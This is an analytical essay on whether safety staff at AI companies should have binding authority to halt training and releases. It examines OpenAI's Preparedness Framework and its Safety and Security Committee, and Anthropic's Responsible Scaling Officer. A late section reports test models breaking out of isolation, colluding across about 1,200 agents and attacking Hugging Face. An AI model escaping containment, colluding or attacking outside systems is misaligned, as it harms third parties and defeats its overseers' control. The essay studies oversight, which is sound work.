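# Binding authority for AI company safety teams to stop training and releases

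## The proposal: safety staff who can say no

Companies that build advanced AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ staff who test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. These staff report what they find, and somebody then decides whether the company goes ahead. In an ordinary company, if the chief executive thinks a model is safe and the head of safety does not, the chief executive's decision stands. Since late 2023, several writers on AI risk have proposed that safety staff should at least be able to stop the company from training the model further or releasing it until they are satisfied.

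Four terms distinguish the versions of this idea. A safety official in an advisory role can recommend a halt but cannot impose one. An official with a veto can block a decision by withholding a required approval. Stop-work authority is the power to halt work already under way until someone has reviewed the concern, and some industries give it to every employee, whatever their rank. An override is the power of someone else, such as the chief executive or the board, to reverse a halt. It matters who holds the override, because a veto that the chief executive can reverse the same day is hardly more than an advisory role.

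The effect of a halt also depends on what it stops. It can interrupt a training run, the long computation that produces a model. It can block internal deployment, which is use of the model inside the company that built it, before or without a public release. Or it can block the public release. An official with power only over releases could keep a model from the public while the company continued to train it and used it for its own research.

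### OpenAI's framework of December 2023

The proposal began as a reply to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a December 2023 policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from the company's models. The policy covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, roughly a model's ability to act, replicate and do AI research without human help. OpenAI would grade each risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after adding safeguards. With safeguards in place, a model had to score medium or below to be released and high or below to be developed further.

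Four parties shared the work of applying these limits. The Preparedness team ran the tests, repeated them whenever a model's effective computing power had more than doubled, and sent a monthly report to the other three. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of staff from across the company, weighed the evidence and recommended what to do. Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone they designated, made the final decision. The board of directors automatically received the paperwork and could reverse the decision or order a different course. If a severe risk developed quickly, the Preparedness team could ask the SAG to treat its report as urgent, but leadership still made the decision.

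OpenAI said openly that its leadership could make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) taking part, because the group had no ability to "filibuster". Leadership also appointed the SAG's members and chair in consultation with the board, and the membership rotated every year. OpenAI called pausing a last resort, though a potentially necessary one.

Under the policy, a score of high stopped deployment automatically, but leadership made the final decision on changes to the scorecard and to the framework itself. A chief executive who thought a rating too severe could therefore reject it without breaking the rule, subject only to the board. OpenAI included two imagined cases to show how the process would run. In one, a newly trained model reaches high risk in persuasion. In the other, the Preparedness team forecasts that a model will reach critical risk in cybersecurity within six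 months. In both cases the SAG accepts the evidence, leadership agrees with the SAG and the board lets the decision stand, so OpenAI gave no example of a disagreement among them.

The headline of SiliconANGLE's *New OpenAI safety team will have power to block high-risk developments* (2023) gave the blocking power to the safety team, but the article's opening sentence correctly assigned it to the board. In the terms used here, the board had an override and the safety team had an advisory role. The staff kept much the same role under the successor policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. Leadership can approve or reject what the SAG recommends, and a board committee oversees the result.

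### Four signatures or two

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the policy in his newsletter that same month, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2023). He was pleased with it on the whole, and particularly liked that the board had some option short of firing the chief executive. He worried that the structure contained no veto points and that it treated decisions to proceed the same way as decisions to halt.

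Leadership's decision to release a model or hold it back would stand unless the board reversed it, and nothing in the policy limited the board to reversing releases. If the SAG urged a halt and the chief executive disagreed, the model would go ahead unless the board intervened. A concern held only by the safety staff would therefore have no effect until they persuaded leadership or the board. Treating both kinds of decision alike is less sensible here than it would be if the two possible mistakes were about equally harmful. A company that wrongly holds back a safe model can release it later, but it may be unable to undo the harm from releasing a dangerous one.

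Mowshowitz would have given the Preparedness team, the SAG, leadership and the board each a veto over releasing a model that might be dangerous, or training one further once it had reached a checkpoint. This would be a new power for the two groups of staff, while the main change for the board would be approving a risky step beforehand instead of reversing it afterwards. That partly addresses another of his worries, that the directors might not be properly consulted or might not feel able to use their power. Reasonable decisions would still remain with leadership, and a reviewer could disagree with one without blocking it.

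Each group would also have a "big red button" to stop things instantly in an emergency, until there had been time for due consideration. This is stop-work authority, and it covers dangers that turn up between checkpoints, which sign-offs miss. Mowshowitz does not specify who would decide that the consideration had been sufficient. The button would only cause a short delay if leadership could restart the work alone, but it would amount to a veto if restarting required all four signatures. His precedent for the whole arrangement was the space shuttle Challenger, where, by his account, engineers could advise against the launch but could not veto it.

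He also thought that OpenAI had set the halt on development too late. If a company stops only after a model reaches the critical level, it already has a model that somebody could steal and that might do damage during training. He wanted development to stop once further work could plausibly bring the model to that level. This seems right, but it makes a reviewer's job harder, because the reviewer would have to block a training run based on a forecast.

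In January 2024, Akash (2024) proposed a narrower version in *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. It would give a veto over development and deployment to two people, the chair of the SAG and the head of the Preparedness team. Akash credited Mowshowitz with the general idea. If the chief executive believes a model is safe but either of these two thinks it has an unacceptably high chance of causing a catastrophe, that seemed to him a good reason not to develop or deploy it.

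Naming two people has practical advantages, because a group needs a rule for reaching decisions before it can refuse anything, and under OpenAI's policy the SAG's chair already made the group's final decisions. But it also makes the veto depend on two appointments. Akash left open whether the board, which could overturn leadership's decisions, could also overturn a veto. Under Mowshowitz's rule it could not, because the board's signature would be only one of the four required.

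A further gap is that, as Akash read the policy, OpenAI could still use a high-risk model internally. In the autonomy category, "high" meant a model that could do open-ended, novel machine-learning work on a production codebase, of a kind that would be a significant step towards a model improving itself. He saw a substantial chance that using such a model internally would lead to an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. He recommended a lower threshold or special procedures for this, not a veto. A veto over "deployment" would address this danger only if the word covered use inside the company.

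Akash did not expect voluntary commitments by individual companies to be enough and was more interested in rules that governments could apply to all of them. But the same ideas appear later in a public setting. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) concerns a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. It combines emergency pauses, which either technical staff or leadership could trigger, with checkpoints that the project could pass only by making a positive case for safety. A board of technical experts would sit above these and have legal authority from Congress to approve or disapprove key decisions such as training a new model.

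### What AI Lab Watch asked for

AI Lab Watch, a website on which Zach Stein-Perlman graded AI companies on safety, does not include a demand for a safety-staff veto. Its October 2024 list, *What AI companies should do*, mentions internal governance only in a footnote of less important or more speculative actions. Stein-Perlman asks there for "structure, mandate, and incentives" that let a company prioritise safety in key decisions, a plan for what the company and its staff would do if it had to pause, and a good process for staff to escalate concerns. A company could meet his request by creating a veto, but could perhaps also meet it if its chief executive listened to safety staff.

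The main text of the list relies on external auditors instead. A company should be presenting its risk assessments and deployment plans to them by the time AI can triple the pace of research, and they would publish summaries and an overall estimate of the risk. This would expose a bad decision but not block it, and Stein-Perlman suspected the benefit might be small if only one company did it.

His scorecard did not fill the gap. The July 2025 version, as AI Lab Watch (2025) presented it, had seven weighted categories, from risk assessment (27% of the total) to planning (6%), and none of them was internal governance. An earlier version had such a category, which gave points for things like whistleblower policies. Of his other writings, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* is the closest in spirit. It examines whether stockholders can overrule the trust that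 elects members of Anthropic's board, so it concerns overrides, but well above the level of safety staff. His *Lab governance reading list* includes Mowshowitz's commentary as optional reading. Stein-Perlman announced in September 2025 that he was no longer maintaining the site.

### Who would get the job

The best objection to the veto came from a commenter on Akash's post, who thought it was quite possibly a good idea but a less obvious one than it looked. The commenter pointed out that giving a post a veto changes who gets the post. People tend to favor the veto because they picture the present head of safety with and without it. They should instead compare the person the company would appoint with a veto to the possibly different person it would appoint as an adviser without one. If the adviser would understand the risks better, or be more independent or more cautious, the company may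 be safer with the adviser. The commenter would rather have someone who spots problems and has to persuade people than someone who has a veto but doesn't spot problems.

How strong this power is depends on who appoints the people who hold it. Under OpenAI's policy, leadership chose the SAG's chair, and the post was expected to rotate. A chief executive who learned that the next chair could block a release would have an obvious motive to choose someone accommodating. Akash did not propose changing how the chair is appointed.

 

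The objection is hard to answer in that form. The natural remedy is for someone other than the chief executive, most plausibly the board, to appoint the official who can say no. William Saunders argues in *Principles for the AGI Race* that when a high-stakes decision cannot wait for wider debate, people without a conflict of interest should at least take part in it. The same principle applies to choosing this official. If the board makes the appointment and only the board can dismiss the official, the chief executive cannot pick a pliable one.

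This answers much of the objection, but not all of it. Directors usually learn about candidates from management. Once the post carries the power to stop the company's main product, they may also avoid a brilliant candidate who worries about risk and prefer a senior person whom everybody finds reasonable. Having the board appoint the official achieves little if the chief executive can still cut the official's staff or control which test results the official sees. Mowshowitz's version is somewhat less vulnerable, since it is harder to fill a whole technical team with compliant people than a single post.

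### An illustration with numbers

Some invented figures illustrate how much depends on these points. They are not estimates of how well anyone at an AI company performs.

Suppose that four reviewers each hold a veto, that each catches a dangerous model 60% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The probability that all four miss it is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, so at least one catches it 97% of the time. Suppose also that each wrongly blocks a safe model 5% of the time. The probability that all four let a safe model through is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, so they block 19% of safe models. If one model in twenty is dangerous, moving from one reviewer to four holds up about seven more safe models for each additional dangerous one stopped. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long the delays last and how bad the danger is. If the delays last a few weeks and the danger is a catastrophe, it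 looks very worthwhile.

The 97% figure holds only if the reviewers make their mistakes independently, and at OpenAI all the parties worked from the Preparedness team's reports. Suppose that 30% of dangerous models show nothing unusual on the team's tests, so that no reviewer can catch them. Each reviewer could still catch 60% of dangerous models overall, by catching about 86% of the rest, but the four together would now stop only 70%. If their judgements always matched, four vetoes would work no better than one. Mowshowitz doubted that any small team could find everything a model can do once the whole internet has access to it, and he wanted some external members on the SAG. Outsiders who ran their own tests would help the group stop more dangerous models than a fifth reviewer reading the same report would.

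The objection about appointments can be worked through the same way. An official with a veto who spots 50% of dangers stops 50% of them, while an adviser who spots 80% and persuades leadership three times in four stops 60%. On these figures, the reader who replied to Akash is right and the company should keep its adviser. But the adviser stops fewer dangers than the official if leadership is persuaded less than 62.5% of the time, and if the board can give the veto post to the more perceptive person, that person stops 80%. Three times in four may also be too high. The dangers that only an unusually perceptive adviser notices are likely to have thin evidence, and leadership will be hardest to persuade about those when a release date is close.

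## Anthropic: an officer who approves decisions with the chief executive

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already had an official of roughly this kind when Mowshowitz and Akash made their proposals. In September 2023 it adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research institute GovAI, the first version committed the company to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO).

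Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out the officer's current duties. It took effect on 8 July and was still in use in mid-November. The officer approves "relevant" decisions to develop or deploy a model, reviews major contracts, oversees how the company carries out the policy, and checks that this work has enough resources. Staff can report suspected breaches to the officer, who also makes judgement calls on what the policy means.

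These powers are used mainly for the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The company's experts assess the dangers of its models, including some used only internally, and collect criticism from colleagues. The report then goes to the chief executive and the RSO, who together make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting development or deployment plans. They then send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which is separate from the shareholders and elects a majority of the directors.

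### If the chief executive says yes and the officer says no

If the chief executive wants to release a model and the RSO refuses, the natural reading is that the RSO has a veto. The two make the determination together, so it needs both of them. But Anthropic has written no rule for a deadlock. The policy does not specify whether one refusal is enough to block a release, whether the dispute goes to the board, or whether the chief executive prevails.

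Anthropic has been more explicit about a smaller matter, the outside review of Risk Reports. It must obtain one if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The RSO, the chief executive, the board and the LTBT can each decide alone that the omissions are that serious. So once a model counts as highly capable, the RSO can force an outside review against the chief executive's wishes. Anthropic could easily have written a similar rule for releases.

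The board might not hear about the dispute either. The chief executive and the RSO must notify it once they have approved a report, and here they would not have approved one. The RSO could still contact a director. If the chief executive released the model anyway, any employee could report a breach, anonymously if they wished. Anthropic promises to investigate such reports and protect the people who make them. It updates the board on all of them quarterly and promptly notifies it of any that it substantiates and that involve a material safety risk, but the model might have been public for weeks by then.

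The RSO could also use the power of interpretation to rule that joint approval means two approvals. A determined chief executive would then have to change the policy or replace the officer. Changing the policy is fairly hard, since the chief executive and the RSO propose amendments and the board approves them in consultation with the LTBT. It may be much easier to replace the officer, because the policy describes the RSO only as "a designated member of staff", without stating who designates this person, for how long, or who can remove them. Chief executives normally assign their staff's roles, so without a rule to the contrary, Anthropic's could probably give the job to somebody else. The deterrent would be the likely resignations and bad publicity, which could be considerable at a company that recruits people on its reputation for safety.

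The policy also leaves gaps in timing. Anthropic does not write a Risk Report for every release, so between reports the RSO relies on the general duty to approve "relevant" decisions, a term the policy does not define. When Anthropic determines that a model in use inside the company poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The next Risk Report discusses whether the decision to use the model looks reasonable in hindsight. This is better than the gap Akash found at OpenAI, but much of the scrutiny may come after the model is already in use. The RSO's listed duties also include no stop-work authority, so an RSO who became alarmed halfway through a training run would have to argue that continuing it was a new decision.

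Even so, few companies have gone this far. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published by Lily Stelling and colleagues in December 2025, graded twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. On the criterion about a risk officer, Anthropic scored 75% and the median company scored 0%. No company scored more than 35% overall. The grades cover only written policies, so the 75% is evidence that Anthropic gave the post substantial duties on paper, but little evidence about how an RSO would fare in a real dispute. Since the grading, Anthropic has also rewritten the rules that the officer applies.

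### What the officer enforces

The first version of the policy gave the RSO a fairly definite rule to enforce. Anthropic defined levels of capability, called AI Safety Levels, and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. An RSO who refused to approve a release could cite a missing safeguard and the company's commitment to pause.

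The promise was never quite as rigid as it sounds. Under a 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if a model needed stronger safeguards that the company was "unable to implement" immediately, Anthropic would act promptly to reduce the interim risk to acceptable levels. The company could also amend the requirements, as it did in May 2025 when it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that one of its security standards had to withstand. But the default was clear enough that Anthropic would have had to explain any departure from it.

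Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the unilateral commitment. Anthropic now sets out two lists of measures for each dangerous capability: its own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever other companies do, and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. A new Frontier Safety Roadmap adds public goals. Anthropic grades itself against these goals but says explicitly that they are not hard commitments. The RSO therefore has to judge whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the benefits of going ahead justify the risks, with far fewer fixed requirements to point to.

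An example from November 2026 shows the difference. One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research. Anthropic treats it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. If a normal year brought a ninefold gain from computing power and better algorithms combined, a year at double that rate would bring an 81-fold gain.

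On 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, noticed that a day earlier the company had published an assessment in which it said it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the assessment concerned a single model and the statement to investors concerned a trend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had read the unredacted version of Anthropic's August Risk Report and calculated from its figures an acceleration of 1.97 times, just below the threshold of 2. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

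Under the older versions, crossing a threshold like this one triggered required safeguards and could lead to a pause. Now it triggers Anthropic's own plans. These include ambitious security research, systematic tests of the models' alignment, and logs of all critical development work, which AI systems search for signs of trouble. The RSO may refuse to approve further development if this work goes badly, but crossing the threshold does not in itself require anyone to stop.

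Anthropic also revised the definition of this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The July change clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall rate was constant or slowing. Anthropic may have good reasons for this, since it wants to detect progress that feeds on itself. But it is awkward that the RSO helps to propose the changes, interprets them, and then approves decisions under them.

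### Should one company pause alone?

Anthropic defends the February rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do. If one of them paused to build safeguards while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

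The strength of the argument depends on the danger. If several competitors already sell models that can help somebody make a pathogen, Anthropic prevents little harm by withholding its own. But if the danger is that a misaligned model working inside Anthropic will sabotage the training of its successors, Anthropic can reduce the risk by stopping, however careless its competitors are. The length of the pause also matters, because a company may lose most of its influence if it falls a year behind but probably won't if it falls six weeks behind.

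Another difficulty is that every company can reason this way. If three developers would each pause only when the other two did, all three might continue even though each would prefer that everyone stopped. Anthropic's answer is that governments or other outside bodies should hold all developers to the same standard. That seems right in the long term, but it leaves open what Anthropic should do until that happens.

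Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, defended it on LessWrong when it came out. He had pushed for the change for about a year, partly because he thought some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. He argued that Anthropic had never bound itself irrevocably, since it could always revise the policy and earlier versions had warned that it might relax key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepted that people had easily got the impression of a firm promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

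Critics replied that Anthropic's own staff had described the policy as binding, and there is good evidence that they had. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the first version, published *RSPs are pauses done right*, a defence of such policies, on LessWrong. Anyone who took a job at Anthropic or opposed stricter regulation because of such descriptions has a fair complaint. The warning in the earlier versions only partly supports Karnofsky, because it concerned a case in which competitors went ahead without comparable safeguards. By Anthropic's own account, it dropped the commitment before that had happened.

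### The commitments that remain

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. The first is if it has developed or is about to develop a highly capable model, one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make the same argument about its own model. Anthropic will then delay as needed until its precautions at least match theirs.

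The case that seems most worrying, and perhaps most likely, falls between these, with several companies close together and at least one of them careless. Anthropic has not committed to delaying in this case. It promises a significant effort to match any competitor's safety measure that is much better than its own and costs no more to implement, but it will not necessarily delay anything to do so.

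In this middle case, however, the board and the LTBT must explicitly approve the Risk Report, in addition to the chief executive and the RSO, if Anthropic's argument for going ahead relies heavily on its models adding little to the risk that other companies' models already create. This comes close to the four signatures that Mowshowitz wanted, and it covers the reasoning that a company in a race will find most tempting. Whether the extra approval is required depends on who decides if the comparison with competitors plays "a major role" in the argument. The policy does not assign that judgement to the board or the LTBT, so it probably falls to the people whose decision would then need the extra approval.

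Anthropic can also stop when no commitment applies. In the update log for version 3.1, Anthropic (2026) explained that it could pause development in any circumstances it thought appropriate, and in the current policy it adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so to improve its models' safety. A promise to consider a pause gives an RSO little to enforce, but an RSO who recommends one is not asking for a departure from the policy.

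Anthropic used this freedom at the end of November 2026. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and improve alignment. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it was also pausing the general release of new advanced models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, attributed the delay to a higher standard of safety rather than to any particular incident. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the company's listing documents that it would not slow down on its own, which turned out to be too pessimistic.

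The delay is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up time for safety without waiting for its competitors. It did not test the RSO's authority, since the chief executive supported the delay and announced it himself. In the accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development in general "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that AI could be built safely. He also wants legislation to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This is much like the rule Anthropic dropped in February, except that it would apply to everyone and the chief executive could not amend it.

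### The officer's independence

Version 3.4 does not name the RSO. In October 2024 Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and a co-founder, would take over the post from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. If Kaplan still holds it, the person who is supposed to be able to refuse the chief executive is a fellow executive who founded the company with him. He would also have a large financial stake in the company. *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* (Dina, 2026) put Amodei's stake at only about 2%, and Amodei has described the seven co-founders' stakes as roughly equal. But Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, so even 2% is worth a fortune.

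Anthropic would not accept such a person as an outside reviewer of its Risk Reports, because those reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationship with anyone who works there. The policy applies neither rule to the RSO. Both rules could hardly apply in full to an insider, who needs to know the research and the people, but Anthropic could have barred the RSO from holding shares or tied the officer's pay to something other than the share price.

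A co-founder with a reputation of his own is harder to intimidate than a hired compliance officer, which weakens the objection that a company would choose somebody pliable for a post with a veto. He could also resign without financial worries, and people would notice. I expect these advantages to help most when the RSO is certain that a release is dangerous. They help less when the evidence is ambiguous, because a co-founder's hopes for the company can then settle the question without any pressure from the chief executive.

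The listing documents show who would settle an escalated dispute. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, describes a structure in which the LTBT, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other stockholder matters. Amodei sits on the board, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, chairs it.

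The LTBT could therefore support an RSO who refused a release, but mostly indirectly. Since April 2026 it has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it approves the reviewers. It could also replace directors, who could replace the chief executive, but this would take longer than most release decisions allow. It can directly veto a risk decision only when the argument for it depends heavily on competitors.

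The LTBT may also lack the board majority it is entitled to elect. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong user loops (2026), reports that in early October, before the listing, the LTBT could elect four of the seven directors, but one of its seats was vacant and the chief executive could break ties. If the three directors the LTBT had elected had sided with the RSO and the other three with Amodei, Amodei would have won.

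In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that under the new structure the founders and employees together can overrule the LTBT, and that it will run the company only once enough founders have left. He also thought the LTBT looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right about the votes and Kaplan is still the RSO, a dispute between the officer and the chief executive could end with a vote by a founders' company to which both belong.

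## OpenAI: an advisory group and a board committee that can delay releases

Anthropic's RSO works inside the company and shares in the decision to release its models. OpenAI splits these roles between two groups. The staff in the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) know the most about a model but still only advise leadership. The power to delay a release belongs to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a few part-time directors who rely on others for information.

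### The advisory group

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 gives the SAG considerable authority over technical questions. The SAG approves the descriptions of how a model might cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It decides whether the policy covers a model when this is unclear, and judges whether a model has reached High or Critical capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. It then assesses the safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. OpenAI wants these proposals to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

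The SAG only makes recommendations, so leadership can release a model whose safeguards the group found insufficient. Staff might find out, because employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation unless the information is highly sensitive. That makes it harder for leadership to reject the group's advice quietly.

The policy is stricter about the Critical level. If a model reaches it, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI left that standard unwritten in April 2025 because it expected to update the policy before any model reached that level.

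It had not done so by September 2026, as Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns to hold OpenAI to its charitable mission, pointed out. In May, OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how it complies with laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) explained that the older policy "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. But California's AI safety law penalizes OpenAI for breaking the newer framework, which, by the coalition's comparison, omits both the promise to stop development at the Critical level and the SAG's responsibility for judging safeguards. The newer framework also mostly covers models that OpenAI deploys externally. OpenAI would therefore face the smallest penalties for breaking the promises that would matter most in a dispute over a halt.

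### How the committee gained its power

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. Its first four members were the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, and Sam Altman, the chief executive (OpenAI, 2024). The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was on it even though it would review his decisions. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined in June.

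Altman left the committee in September 2024, when it gained the authority to delay launches, according to Fortune (2024). Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) said the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", which left it unclear whether the committee could delay a release on its own.

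The committee's position became more secure in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company and appoints its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, each obtained commitments from OpenAI in return for not objecting to the reorganisation. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains that state's commitments in a signed agreement, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar terms.

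Under these commitments, the SSC belongs to the Foundation, not the company. Its chair cannot be a company director, but can attend all company board meetings and receives the same information as the directors. The SSC can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that Kolter told the Associated Press the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The main change was that two outside officials could now defend those powers.

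### What the committee can stop

The SSC has explicit power over releases, but its power over training is arguable. The agreement with California gives it oversight of safety practices in "model development and deployment", and requires a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. Training is part of development, so the SSC could argue that a dangerous training run needs its approval. But the only halt mentioned in the agreement is a halt to releases, which is described as the upper limit of the measures the SSC can require, so OpenAI could reply that stopping a training run exceeds that limit.

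Internal deployment raises the same difficulty because few people would call it a release. The contract might settle both questions, but OpenAI had not published it by September 2026, when Not For Private Gain asked the company to disclose the relevant wording.

The agreement also contains no rule on whether the Foundation's full board can reverse the SSC. The board gave the committee its powers by written consent in September 2024, and a board can usually withdraw powers it has delegated or appoint different members. OpenAI has promised California that the SSC will keep its power to halt releases, and must give notice before making any material change to the committee's authority. Replacing a few members would be easier, because the notice rule does not cover membership and the agreement names Kolter as chair only at the time of the restructuring. The chief executive can appoint the SAG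 alone, but he would need the board's support to replace members of the SSC.

If the company released a model against the SSC's decision, the Foundation could invoke its contract or remove the company's directors. The California Attorney General could take a dispute over the agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. Not For Private Gain quotes Kathleen Jennings, who holds that office, as saying that her staff are "not shy to go into the courtroom". OpenAI's safety staff are not parties to the California agreement, so they would have to persuade the Foundation or one of the attorneys general to act.

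All of this protects the SSC's right to say no. An attorney general would find it much harder to sue if the committee had that power and did not use it, and its membership gives some reason to worry that it might not. As of early September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board, so the other members of the SSC were helping to run the company they might have to stop.

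The commitments partly address this by requiring the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the interests of shareholders, when they decide on safety and security. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a director has obeyed this rule, because a director who fears that a delay would hurt the company can sincerely argue that a weaker OpenAI would be worse for the mission.

### What Kolter has disclosed

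In the Associated Press interview in November 2025, Kolter said the SSC could "request delays" of releases until the company had taken certain measures. When O'Brien asked whether it had ever had to halt a release or require changes to one, Kolter declined to answer because the committee's proceedings are confidential.

He was more forthcoming when he later testified in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk brought against the company. According to Not For Private Gain, he said that the SSC had twice "sort of formally requested" a delay, and that on many other occasions it had in effect delayed a model by asking questions or wanting more data before its final review. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

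Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the SSC does more than approve what it receives. The committee's questions may matter more than its formal power, since management has a reason to prepare better evidence if it expects the committee to ask for it. But it is unclear from the testimony how long the delays lasted or what prompted them. Because management did not resist the requests, it is also unclear whether they would have bound a chief executive who wanted to go ahead.

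The committee's access to information is weaker than its legal authority. Under OpenAI's 2024 arrangement, company leadership briefs the SSC on safety tests for major releases, although the committee also has regular contact with the safety and security teams. If a briefing omitted a worrying result, a part-time director might not know to ask for it. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

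The Foundation could probably change this. Under the agreement with California, the company must give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably requires, including access to models and research. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Even two or three full-time researchers who could run their own tests would make the SSC much less dependent on management's account of a model.

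### Hugging Face and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models it was testing had broken out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 agents, which were not supposed to be in contact, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them joined the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

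None of these decisions concerned a release, so they fell outside the SSC's clearest power. According to Not For Private Gain, it is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. Giving all staff the authority to stop work might have helped, but only if somebody had recognised the danger. The responders seem to have lacked an understanding of what they were seeing at least as much as the power to stop it.

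OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some for a forthcoming model called Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and that it was pausing internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It held back some larger training runs for future versions beyond the two weeks, and restarted the largest on 28 August.

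OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating, the first OpenAI had given any model. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI nevertheless judged its safeguards sufficient and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. It restricted the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, which Fortune (2026) reported would include the US government. OpenAI acknowledged that these limits would also hamper some legitimate defensive work (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*).

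The delay shows that the Preparedness Framework had some effect. It also shows how much discretion the Critical-level rule leaves. OpenAI must halt development until it has "specified" suitable safeguards, and it announced a list of new security controls on the same day as the possible Critical rating. A company can write such a list much faster than it can establish that the controls work. The policy separately requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, but leadership makes the final decision on whether they do.

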